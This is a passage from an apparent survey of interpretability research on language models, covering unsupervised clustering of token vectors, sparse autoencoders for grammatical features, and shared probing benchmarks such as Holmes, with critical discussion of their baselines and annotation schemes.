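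$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2,$$

where variance means the sum of squared distances from the average. Merging two single tokens that are a distance of 2 apart adds 2. Merging two clusters of 50 tokens whose averages are equally far apart adds 100. The rule therefore tends to merge small clusters first and to keep cluster sizes fairly even, whether or not the model's own groupings are even.

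The algorithm stopped at 1,000 clusters, and annotators examined a random sample of 279. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words shown larger, alongside the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 clusters (87.1 per cent) to be meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters could be merged with their nearest neighbour in the hierarchy to form a larger meaningful group.

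Some of the distinctions are finer than those in any standard tag set. One cluster contained decimal numbers used in percentages and its neighbour those used for sums of money, though the Penn Treebank tags both as cardinal numbers. Other clusters separated land animals from sea animals, or collected references to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. One grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Maid", even where the sentence did not indicate anybody's sex. Dalvi and colleagues take this as a sign of bias learned from the training text.

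The 87.1 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Under the guidelines, annotators accepted a cluster if its words were similar in meaning, syntax or form, so a shared suffix was enough. Clusters of static word embeddings might well have passed nearly as often. The reported agreement, a kappa of 0.61, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares each of three annotators with a consolidated answer based on their own judgements, rather than with the other annotators.

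### Comparing the clusters with existing tags

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing schemes. They trained classifiers on annotated data, used them to tag the news text, and counted a match if at least 90 per cent of a cluster's tokens shared a tag.

| Existing category | Clusters that match (%) |
|---|---|
| Penn Treebank part of speech | 30 |
| Capitalisation | 23 |
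| Semantic tag | 10 |
| Categorial grammar tag | 8.7 |
| Phrase chunk | 6.3 |
| WordNet category | 3.9 |
| First word of the sentence | 3.5 |

When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30 to 50 per cent. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser word classes than the Penn Treebank's. Merging tags can never lower the number of matches, since a cluster that is 90 per cent singular nouns is also at least 90 per cent nouns. But the size of the increase shows how many clusters match a coarse tag without matching a fine one. For example, one cluster of food and plant words mixed singular and plural nouns, so it matched only the coarse tag "noun".

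A cluster that matches no existing category is not necessarily a new one. Dalvi and colleagues found that some of these clusters combined two existing categories, some had an obvious basis that no tag set covered, such as a cluster of compound words, and some made no sense to them. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the same method, which they called ConceptX, to every layer of seven models and compared the clusters with a similar range of existing categories. The share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6 per cent in XLNet to 72.4 per cent in the multilingual XLM-R. They also found that combinations of three existing categories could explain most of the rest.

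The detailed results from Sajjad and colleagues suggest that XLM-R scored highest because many clusters grouped words that shared a string of letters. These clusters counted as matches with a human-defined category, just as clusters of nouns did, even when the shared letters had no meaning. They made up as many as 48 per cent of clusters and dominated the lower layers of the multilingual models, which split words into many short fragments. Sajjad and colleagues instead suggest that XLM-R scored highest because training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties.

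### Choosing the words, the number of clusters and the names

Before clustering, Dalvi and colleagues discarded words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words such as prepositions, determiners and auxiliaries. They did this to save memory, because the algorithm compares every pair of vectors and needs about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors. But the filter also removed words with a mainly grammatical function, so "from" and "has", on which UD and SUD disagree, could not appear in any cluster. The remaining words were fairly rare, many of them names and technical terms, which naturally group by topic.

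Sajjad and colleagues used a different filter with a similar effect. They kept words with at least ten occurrences and took ten examples of each, giving 250,000 vectors for 25,000 words. English has perhaps 300 function words, which make up nearly half of ordinary text but would supply only about 3,000 of these vectors, or just over one per cent.

Researchers must also choose the number of clusters. Two standard methods for choosing it automatically gave unreliable results, so Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 to avoid both huge clusters and a large number of tiny ones. Sajjad and colleagues also used 1,000 and found that other values gave consistent results. This suggests that the share of clusters matching existing tags is fairly stable, but the clusters themselves still depend on the number chosen, because a larger number must divide some groups more finely. If the algorithm had stopped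 one merge later, the percentages and the sums of money might have been a single category. Later studies chose 600, 400 or 350 clusters, and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) followed an earlier setup with 400 when it used the method as a baseline.

Annotators then had to name the clusters, building up a list of labels from nothing as they worked. They ended with 174 labels (an appendix gives 183), of which 152 concern meaning, 11 the form of the word, 10 its grammatical class and only one its syntax. These counts do not establish that BERT's final layer is organised mostly by meaning, because the guidelines told annotators to consider meaning first, syntax second and anything else after that. The counts are also of different labels rather than clusters, so "proper noun" counts once however many clusters it applies to, while Dutch names, Swedish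 names and ice hockey each count separately.

Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) describe the annotation platform in *ConceptX* and also offer it for other projects. The platform can suggest a name for a cluster by matching it with parts of speech, WordNet categories and other existing labels. This saves work, but annotators then see labels from the old schemes first, which carries the same risk that Schroeder and colleagues found for suggestions from language models.

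Dalvi and colleagues used the named clusters to train a classifier, which then labelled almost a million tokens of other text. It assigned held-out tokens to clusters with a precision of 75 per cent, so they kept only labels with a confidence of at least 97 per cent. They intend the resulting dataset, BERT ConceptNet, as a benchmark for future interpretability studies. A supervised probe trained on this dataset could find distinctions that the Penn Treebank lacks, but only those among the dataset's 174 labels.

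### Labels written by language models

Naming clusters by hand is slow, so Dalvi and colleagues annotated only BERT's final layer and used existing tags to compare the others. More recent studies have used language models to name the clusters.

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used clusters to explain individual predictions. They found the words that contributed most to a prediction, looked up the clusters those words belonged to, and asked ChatGPT to describe the connection. Four people rated the explanations of 50 predictions. These raters generally found the clusters helpful, but mostly rated ChatGPT's text as neither helping nor hindering. When the model's prediction was wrong, ChatGPT mostly replied that there was no relationship.

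Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, applied the approach to programming code. They divided about 310,000 tokens from each layer into 350 clusters, again leaving out very frequent tokens, such as `int` and the semicolon, because these formed large, uninformative clusters. Computer science students labelled 500 clusters by hand. GPT-4o then labelled clusters, at first without the surrounding code, and made mistakes such as calling `<` an opening bracket where it restricted a data type. The researchers then added context, examples from the human annotation and rules for difficult cases.

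This produced 1,724 different labels, which the researchers reduced by hand to 43. They then annotated the clusters with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a dictionary of semantic labels. By that stage the language model was apparently limited to a list that people had drawn up, much as a supervised probe is. Twenty-one clusters that fitted none of the roles received the label "Unclear Behavioral Role".

An expert judged GPT-4o's semantic labels to be better than the students' in 83.2 per cent of cases, and its syntactic labels to be better in 38.4 per cent. These figures come from one person, and the questions named GPT-4o, so the comparison does not seem to have been blind. They show that a language model can write more informative labels than students can, but not that the labels describe what the code model has grouped together. A fluent labeller can find a theme in almost any list of words, and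 a control with random lists would measure how often this happens.

Sharma and colleagues also matched the clusters with a code parser's categories. At the 90 per cent threshold, 328 of the 350 clusters from CodeBERT's final layer matched a category, but only 96 clusters from UniXcoder, a similar model, did. After UniXcoder was fine-tuned on the parser's categories, 343 of its clusters matched. Clustering uses no labels, but labels used to train the model can still affect the clusters. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) had already used the same kind of clustering to study how fine-tuning changes representations.

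The clusters also varied with details that don't affect what the code does. Matching clusters had an average overlap of 0.68 after variables were renamed, where 1 means no change, and 0.53 after statements were reordered. Sharma and colleagues regard the clusters as robust overall, but an overlap of 0.68 means that variable names noticeably influence them.

### Larger samples and newer models

The memory limit that led Dalvi and colleagues to discard frequent words no longer applies. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to replace each token's vector with the nearest entry in a learned list and reconstruct the original vector from that entry. Tokens that share an entry form a group. The method took nine minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 tokens from the language model Qwen2.5-3B. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes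 for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples.

Even so, Yu, Garg and colleagues kept a frequency filter and a limit of 20 examples per word to compare their results with earlier ones. They also removed common function words and punctuation from the lists they showed to the three language models that served as judges. They acknowledge that the length of the learned list affects how fine the groups are.

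They did test whether the groups matter to the model's output, by removing a group's average direction from the vector behind a prediction. In a RoBERTa model that detects toxic comments, this changed the model's confidence by 0.47. Groups from hierarchical clustering and from K-means, a simpler algorithm, each gave 0.48. The three methods draw different boundaries but give nearly the same results, so this test, like amnesic probing, cannot show which boundaries are right.

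Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, sampled 100,000 tokens from ordinary English text without the word filter, so function words appeared about as often as they normally do. Instead of fixing the number of clusters, they used an algorithm that finds dense regions among the vectors and can leave a token unassigned. A language model then classified each cluster as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. Across all layers, 45.1 per cent of the clusters from Llama-3.1-8B were syntactic and 45.7 per cent semantic. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53.2 and 39.8 per cent.

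These proportions are very different from the single syntactic label in BERT ConceptNet. The word filter probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also differ in their models, layers, clustering methods and naming instructions. Running Specht and colleagues' procedure on the same model with and without function words would measure the filter's effect.

Specht and colleagues still had to set a minimum cluster size of 50 tokens, which rules out rare categories, as a small number of clusters would. Across their models and layers, the median share of tokens that fell into any cluster was about 45 per cent, dropping from roughly 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. The methods of Dalvi and Sharma assign every token to a cluster, so they cannot measure how many tokens lie outside any dense group.

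## Sparse autoencoders as a search for unlabelled features

Clustering puts a token in at most one group, but a word can have many properties. "Dogs" is a noun, is plural and refers to animals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents each vector as a sum of a few features from a list that can contain more than 100,000. It learns the list without labels, so it could in principle find a property that no annotator has marked. Most linguistic studies have instead used SAEs to look for properties that linguists had already named.

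### Encoding, sparsity and reconstruction

Training starts with the vectors that a frozen language model computes for a large body of text. For each vector $h$, the encoder gives every feature a score and keeps only the $K$ highest. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from those features alone. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

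TopK sets all but the $K$ largest scores to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative scores that remain. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z$ specifies how much of each direction to add. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2$. Another design has no fixed $K$ and adds a penalty to the loss instead:

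$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature strengths, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. Without a constraint like this, an SAE with more features than the vector has numbers could copy the vector.

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers and an SAE has three features: "noun" with direction (1, 0), "plural" with direction (0, 1) and "verb" with direction (−1, 0). The encoder scores each feature by how far the vector extends in that feature's direction. If the vector for "dogs" is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −2. With $K = 2$, the SAE keeps "noun" and "plural" and rebuilds the vector exactly, as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). With $K = 1$, it keeps only "noun" and produces (2, 0), which has an error of 1.

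An SAE limited to one feature per word could avoid this error by learning a combined feature, "plural noun", that points towards (2, 1). That feature would rebuild "dogs" by itself, with a strength of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The penalty is also lower for the combined feature, at $2.24\lambda$ compared with $3\lambda$ for the separate features. But separate features can be reused for "dog" and "they", which matters if the list is short. The sparsity setting and the length of the list therefore affect whether "plural" appears as a category of its own.

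The features a sparse autoencoder learns are numbered but have no labels. To label one, researchers usually give a language model some texts in which the feature is strongly active and others in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the label, they have a language model mark which texts in a sample contain the proposed concept, then compare those marks with the feature's activity.

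*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which four features were active on the word "growing", two of which together captured the "-ing" form of "grow". The example was chosen for its clarity, and the paper notes that more features are usually active, some of them hard to interpret. Feature descriptions can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated Italian examples from others almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

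### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and their co-authors argue that SAEs are especially powerful for finding out which concepts matter, but that simple methods tend to work better when a researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or make a model express it. The concepts an SAE finds may already be familiar. A researcher may understand surprise, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline.

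Supervised probing always starts from a known concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes for such concepts, using 113 yes-or-no datasets and the language model Gemma-2-9B. They measured whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the model's raw vectors, would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

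Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no average improvement with little training data, very unequal classes or randomly wrong labels. SAEs might have helped more in these difficult conditions, since a ready-made list of concepts should reduce how much a probe has to learn. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one case, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French (0.5 is chance).

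An earlier study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its baseline was too weak. Their SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets when using only the last token of each text. This share rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes used every token, but fell to 8.7 per cent when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token.

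*AxBench* (2025) tested SAEs on 500 concepts. Peng and colleagues report that four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, beat the SAE at detecting the concepts. Prompting and further training also beat SAEs at getting a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a fluent and relevant answer. After these two studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority.

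The detection results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, which implies that an SAE's features cannot contain more information about a label than the vector they are computed from. The features could still make that information easier to extract, but on these datasets they generally did not.

Peng and Movva's paper cites two main successes in discovering unknown concepts. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors for texts such as news headlines, selected the features that best predicted a target such as readers' engagement, and had a language model name them. The named features became hypotheses about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues used closely related networks to study how a language model completes a rhyming couplet. When the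 first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Experiments that changed the features supported the explanation that the model plans its rhyme.

Neither success concerns grammatical categories, and Kantamneni and colleagues' results weaken the contrast between known and unknown. They found a feature that was active mainly on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, the collection from linguistics publications. Some of the sentences that activated it were labelled "grammatical" but looked ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority vote much more often than logistic regression did.

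This is what one would hope for from an unsupervised method, because the feature's direction did not come from the disputed labels. But the language models may be wrong about many of these sentences, since native speakers disagreed with only 13 per cent of the labels in an earlier check. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the suspicious sentences with the SAE, but logistic regression could also pick out such sentences. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE feature likewise led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, an artefact they could also have found by examining an ordinary classifier.

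### Linguistic features found with SAEs

The 2025 and 2026 studies of SAEs and grammar mostly look for features that match known phenomena. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 145 linguistic phenomena from textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese. For each, they collected 50 sentences that contained the phenomenon and 50 minimally changed versions that did not, such as "eats" in place of "is eaten". They then looked for features in Llama-3.1-8B that switched on when the phenomenon was present and off when it was absent, and used GPT-4o to examine the ten best candidates.

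Jing and colleagues cover politeness, similes and other phenomena that treebanks don't label, which widens the range of properties researchers can study. But they supplied every category themselves. Their evidence that the model uses the features is also uneven. Strengthening features for politeness made the output more polite in 60 per cent of trials, against 32 per cent for random features. Switching off features for similes reduced similes in 48 per cent of trials, against 52 per cent for random features.

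Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, relied on UD treebank labels to choose their features, so a property that UD leaves out could not have appeared in their results. They trained probes on annotations in 23 languages for properties such as number, gender and tense, using only properties labelled in at least six of the languages. For each probe, they identified the 32 SAE features with the most influence on its output. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. This overlap is a discovery about how the model organises familiar categories, since a separate probe for each language could not have revealed it.

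Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested how well SAE features match UD's 17 word classes. They used an English treebank of 252,284 tokens and an SAE with 131,072 features for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. They trained a classifier for each class, ranked the features by their weight in it, and counted how many of the top features they needed for at least one to be active on 95 per cent of the class's words. The features did not correspond to the classes one to one. The researchers needed 498 features to cover all the classes, and 12 per cent of these counted for more than one class.

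A classifier restricted to the 498 features labelled 89 per cent of test words correctly, about as many as one that used all the features. The model's raw vectors at the same layer gave 92 per cent, and the vectors that enter its first layer, before any context, gave 88 per cent. Bondielli and colleagues ran a control with random labels, which scored 54 per cent, and concluded that the identity of the word plays a minor role, but given the first-layer result, that role may be large. They themselves suggest that classes such as determiners need few features because a handful of features for particular words could cover their few word forms.

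Some of the mismatches may come from the annotation scheme. The features selected for subordinating conjunctions were often active on prepositions too, which Bondielli and colleagues attribute partly to words such as "after" and "since" that belong to both classes. The Penn Treebank gives both classes the same tag, IN, so this overlap would not count as an error under its scheme, and repeating the analysis with Penn tags would be easy. A better match would not prove that the model merges the two classes, because the features might only track the word "after". Bondielli and colleagues also think that annotation conventions explain some of the overlap for interjections, which can include "like", "well" and "God".

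In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) come closest to finding a distinction missing from the labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. When they removed the plural features from the subject of "the men in the park", the model continued with "is" instead of "are". Adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect. The corresponding singular features were less effective. Results were similar in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

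Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the models represent number as privative, meaning that the plural is marked and the singular is the absence of a mark. Standard annotation schemes give singular and plural nouns one label each, so a probe trained on those labels could be perfectly accurate without revealing this asymmetry. The result shows that an SAE can uncover an asymmetry within a category whose labels are symmetrical. The SAE did not find a new category, because the researchers chose number agreement in advance and linguists already had the idea of a privative feature. The weaker effect of the singular features could also mean that the SAE failed to isolate the right one.

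### The shapes of concept that an SAE can find

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, but they still depend on assumptions about the features they look for. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder's design limits the region of vectors in which a feature can be active. An SAE can therefore give a concept its own feature only if the concept occupies a region of a suitable shape.

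| SAE design | Where a feature can be active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU, which also ignores scores below a threshold | On one side of a flat boundary | The same |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle, and each takes up the same number of dimensions |

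A ReLU feature thus has the same kind of boundary as a linear probe. Suppose a model arranges small, medium and large numbers in order along a line. One flat boundary can separate the small numbers from the rest, and another can separate the large ones, but no single flat boundary can isolate the medium ones. A ReLU SAE therefore could not have a feature that was active only for medium numbers, even if the model treated them as a group. A TopK SAE might have one if the three groups differed in angle, because whether a TopK feature is active also depends on the activations of the other features.

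TopK has a different weakness. It allows the same number of active features for every token, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. Earlier research found that models can encode truth along one direction but arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed another SAE, SpaDE, to handle both curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it identified concepts that the other designs missed. They conclude that no design will be best for every model. Researchers therefore need some knowledge of how a model arranges the concepts they are looking for before they can choose the right design.

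These assumptions are still much weaker than those of a treebank. Assuming flat boundaries does not determine whether "from" or "room" is the head of "from the room", or whether prepositions and conjunctions form one class. An SAE can miss a category whose shape does not fit its assumptions, but it does not need anyone to have labelled the category.

Another reply, from Peng, Movva and their co-authors, is that once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for it directly and check whether it predicts what they thought it did. They then no longer need the feature, so its flaws do less harm than if it were used as a detector. For grammar, someone would have to define the new category and annotate examples of it. The definition would have its own borderline cases, but the category would at least have come from the model's vectors.

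### Whether different SAEs find the same features

A more damaging objection is that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings, but with different random seeds, can learn substantially different features. If one run finds a feature for small numbers and another does not, the feature may come from the SAE's training rather than from the language model.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, traced part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature strengths in a single step. They tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from known features, so they could compare the learned directions with the true ones. With 3,072 equally common features, the average similarity was 0.98 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, where 1 is a perfect match. With 12,288 features, it dropped to 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK.

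ConSDL, an alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), has no encoder. For each vector, it searches step by step for the best combination of features and then updates the feature directions. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On vision and language models, its feature directions were 17.6 per cent more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE methods, and its feature strengths were 35.9 per cent more consistent.

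In the artificial data, the methods that agreed best between runs also came closest to the true features. This pattern may not hold in real models, because Choi and colleagues built the artificial vectors by adding up a few features, which is the structure their method looks for. If a language model stored some concepts in another way, ConSDL could make the same mistake in every run.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much of the apparent instability is to be expected. In their theory, a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of basic, or "atomic", features. An SAE too small to hold them all learns the most common ones in its training text, and a larger SAE learns those plus rarer ones. SAEs with different sizes or training texts will therefore differ but should share many features.

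They tested this on two models that produce vectors for whole texts. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the share that matched was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent.

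The theory also addresses the problem of feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predicted that the broad feature would return in a still larger SAE, and they found cases where it did. This would matter for grammar, since a category such as "noun" might disappear at one size and reappear at another. However, they looked at word prefixes, geography and species, not syntax. Their theory requires a suitable sparsity setting, as the "plural noun" example suggests, and assumes that vectors are sums of a few features. The results support that assumption, but 30 per cent of even the small SAEs' features lacked a match at every larger size. A rare grammatical construction may also need a very large SAE, because SAEs learn common features first.

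### Scoring discovery against existing labels

Researchers also need a way to score what an SAE finds, because agreement between runs does not show that a feature is meaningful. Most use labels. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) explain that a new finding cannot be scored against a known answer, so they tested whether an SAE for images could rediscover objects that people had labelled. By their measure, it found 26 per cent of the labelled classes, compared with 3 per cent for k-means clustering and 8 per cent for principal component analysis. They regard rediscovery as a necessary first step and leave the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

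Language researchers also use known labels to evaluate features found without them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tested its discovery method by checking whether groups of similar SAE activations matched the 20 languages of its prompts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* defined the correct concepts as pairs of a syntactic position and a word, such as "subject" with "actor". Ordinary SAEs scored lower than SAEs trained to match those pairs, which the paper describes as expected because the ordinary SAEs were trained without concept labels.

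Such scores can penalise an SAE for departing from the annotation scheme. *Feature Hedging* (2025) evaluated SAEs by whether their best few features could identify seven Penn Treebank tags, including IN, which covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for all IN words, while another has a separate feature for each of the two groups. If the test allows only one feature per tag, the first SAE scores higher, although the second makes a distinction that UD's annotators also make. With UD tags, the ranking would be reversed. Researchers who choose an SAE design by such scores therefore favour designs that reproduce the existing categories.

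Rediscovering known features is still a sensible minimum requirement, since a method that cannot find plural nouns is unlikely to find anything subtler. A test of discovery would need evidence that does not come from the labels, such as how the model's verbs changed when Solinsky and Pakhomov removed a feature. They still needed to know that "men" is plural and that "are" agrees with it, but no annotator had to decide in advance whether singular nouns carry a mark of their own.

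## Shared test sets for probing

Probe scores are hard to compare across studies because tag sets differ. Hewitt and Liang's probe tagged 97 per cent of words correctly from ELMo's vectors, while Bondielli and colleagues' probe reached 92 per cent with Llama-3-8B, a far larger and newer model. The two groups used different tags, sentences, layers and classifiers, so we cannot conclude from these scores that ELMo represents word classes better.

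In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) found that few probing studies overlap enough to compare directly. They searched about 28,000 papers published between 2015 and August 2023 for the words "probe" and "probing", checked 493 candidates by hand and added some older studies that used other terms. The resulting 274 studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but only three models were tested on more than a fifth of the tasks. BERT was tested on 72 per cent of the tasks and RoBERTa on 42 per cent. Part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, was tried on only 23 per cent of the models. Studies of the probing method itself used just 36 tasks, so researchers have checked the method on only a small share of the tasks they use it for.

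A shared test set fixes the sentences, the labels and the split between training and test data, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the models. A few designers also choose the annotation scheme for everyone who uses the set.

### Ten sentence-level tasks

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced an early and influential set in *What you can cram into a single vector*. To compare systems that turn a whole sentence into one vector, they designed ten tasks that need only that vector. The sentences come from a large collection of books and are 5 to 28 words long. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, too many to label by hand.

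| Task | What the classifier predicts | Source of the labels | Estimated ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length ranges | Word count | 100 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Word search | 100 |
| Word order | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | Program that alters sentences | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | Depth of the sentence's tree, from 5 to 12 | Parser | 84.0 |
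| Top constituents | Sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | Parser | 84.0 |
| Tense | Tense of the main verb | Parser | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | Parser | 88.0 |
| Object number | Singular or plural object | Parser | 86.5 |
| Odd word out | Whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | Program that alters sentences | 81.2 |
| Clause order | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | Program that alters sentences | 85.0 |

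Half of the tasks rely on the Stanford Parser, a program that assigns word classes and sentence structure. To estimate the ceiling for these five, one of the researchers checked the parser's labels for 200 sentences per task and found that 12 to 16 per cent of the sentences were labelled wrongly. For the altered sentences, the ceiling is based on the judgements of crowdworkers, who could not always spot the change because some altered sentences are acceptable.

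The parser's errors affected the results. Conneau and colleagues trained one network to output the same parser's trees and then probed its sentence vectors. The probe matched 95.1 per cent of the labels for subject number, well above the ceiling of 88 per cent. They concluded that the network had learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

A network may benefit in this way without being trained on the parser's trees. Translation networks trained without them also exceeded the ceilings for tense, subject number and object number, though by less. An average of static word embeddings scored 89.1 on tense, where the ceiling is 85. Some of this could be chance, since a check of 200 sentences has a margin of error of about five points either way. But the probe also trains on 100,000 labels from the parser, so it can learn any mistake the parser makes regularly. A high score on these tasks therefore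 partly measures agreement with the parser.

### Edge probing and LINSPECTOR

The edge-probing collection relies mainly on human annotation. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) put eight kinds of task into a common format, in which the probe labels one or two stretches of a sentence. Five of the eight use OntoNotes, a large corpus annotated for parts of speech, phrases, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Dependency labels come from EWT, the UD treebank of web text. Ratings of semantic properties, such as whether a participant is aware of the event, come from sentences in the Penn Treebank and EWT. The eighth task, labelling relations, uses a 2010 competition dataset with nine relations, such as cause and effect. The collection also includes a second coreference set, made up of sentences with deliberately difficult pronouns.

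The common format let Tenney and colleagues compare four models on the same examples. BERT-large scored 2.7 points higher than ELMo on average and 7.4 points higher on coreference in OntoNotes. The models did much better than a baseline that ignored context on syntactic tasks, but only slightly better on semantic tasks.

Each of these tasks assumes a particular annotation scheme. In the phrase task, the probe receives "is a global brand" as a unit and only has to label it a verb phrase. UD has no such unit, because it links words directly. A model whose vectors grouped the words differently might still pass, since the probe doesn't have to find where the phrase begins and ends. For semantic roles, the collection uses PropBank's numbered labels, so the experiment by Kuznetsov and Gurevych applies directly and suggests what the collection could miss. Later work also found that repeated items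 inflate scores on several of the collection's datasets.

Both collections are in English. LINSPECTOR, which Gözde Gül Şahin and colleagues published in 2020, has 15 tasks in 24 languages, though not every task suits every language. Most of the tasks concern single words rather than sentences, such as identifying a noun's case or telling a real word from an invented one. The grammatical labels come mainly from UniMorph, a database of inflected word forms and their features. UniMorph works well for languages that mark grammar with word endings, but a list of isolated words cannot supply labels for sentence structure. Relying on it also makes its set of features the common standard for all 24 languages.

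### How Holmes was assembled

Holmes is much larger, with 208 English datasets on 66 phenomena. Waldis and colleagues took data or definitions from 33 earlier works. They started with established resources such as OntoNotes and EWT, then added less familiar ones, for example on rhetorical structure. They also included topics that researchers had rarely or never probed, such as negation and word difficulty. In practice, a phenomenon could be included only if somebody had already labelled it or a program could produce the labels.

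| Type | Datasets | Main sources of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Sentence templates |
| Syntax | 75 | Sentence templates, treebanks, Conneau's parser |
| Semantics | 67 | Ratings of semantic properties, role labels, sentence templates |
| Reasoning | 19 | Texts annotated for negation and speculation, fill-in-the-gap questions |
| Discourse | 28 | Annotated rhetorical and discourse relations, coreference |

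The counts are approximate, since another list in the paper has 26 datasets under morphology, but by any count two sources supply a large share. BLiMP, the benchmark of sentence pairs, supplies 67 datasets, and Zorro, a similar set that accompanied a model trained on child-directed language, supplies 21. Together they make up 42 per cent of Holmes. Another 20 datasets each cover one semantic property of participants, while a single dataset covers the whole UD system of dependency labels.

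The five types are also partly arbitrary. Holmes classes sentence length as syntax, although Conneau and colleagues called it a surface property that requires no linguistic knowledge. Syntax also includes a readability score calculated from the text by a formula. A model's average for syntax therefore combines its scores on tasks as different as counting words and recognising ungrammatical questions.

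Holmes covers only English because, according to Waldis and colleagues, English has the widest range of models and resources, including carefully prepared corpora. They also state that the benchmark inherits the biases of the datasets it reuses. Their example is the treatment of gender, such as missing newer pronouns, rather than the choice of a grammatical theory.

### From a treebank to a probing dataset

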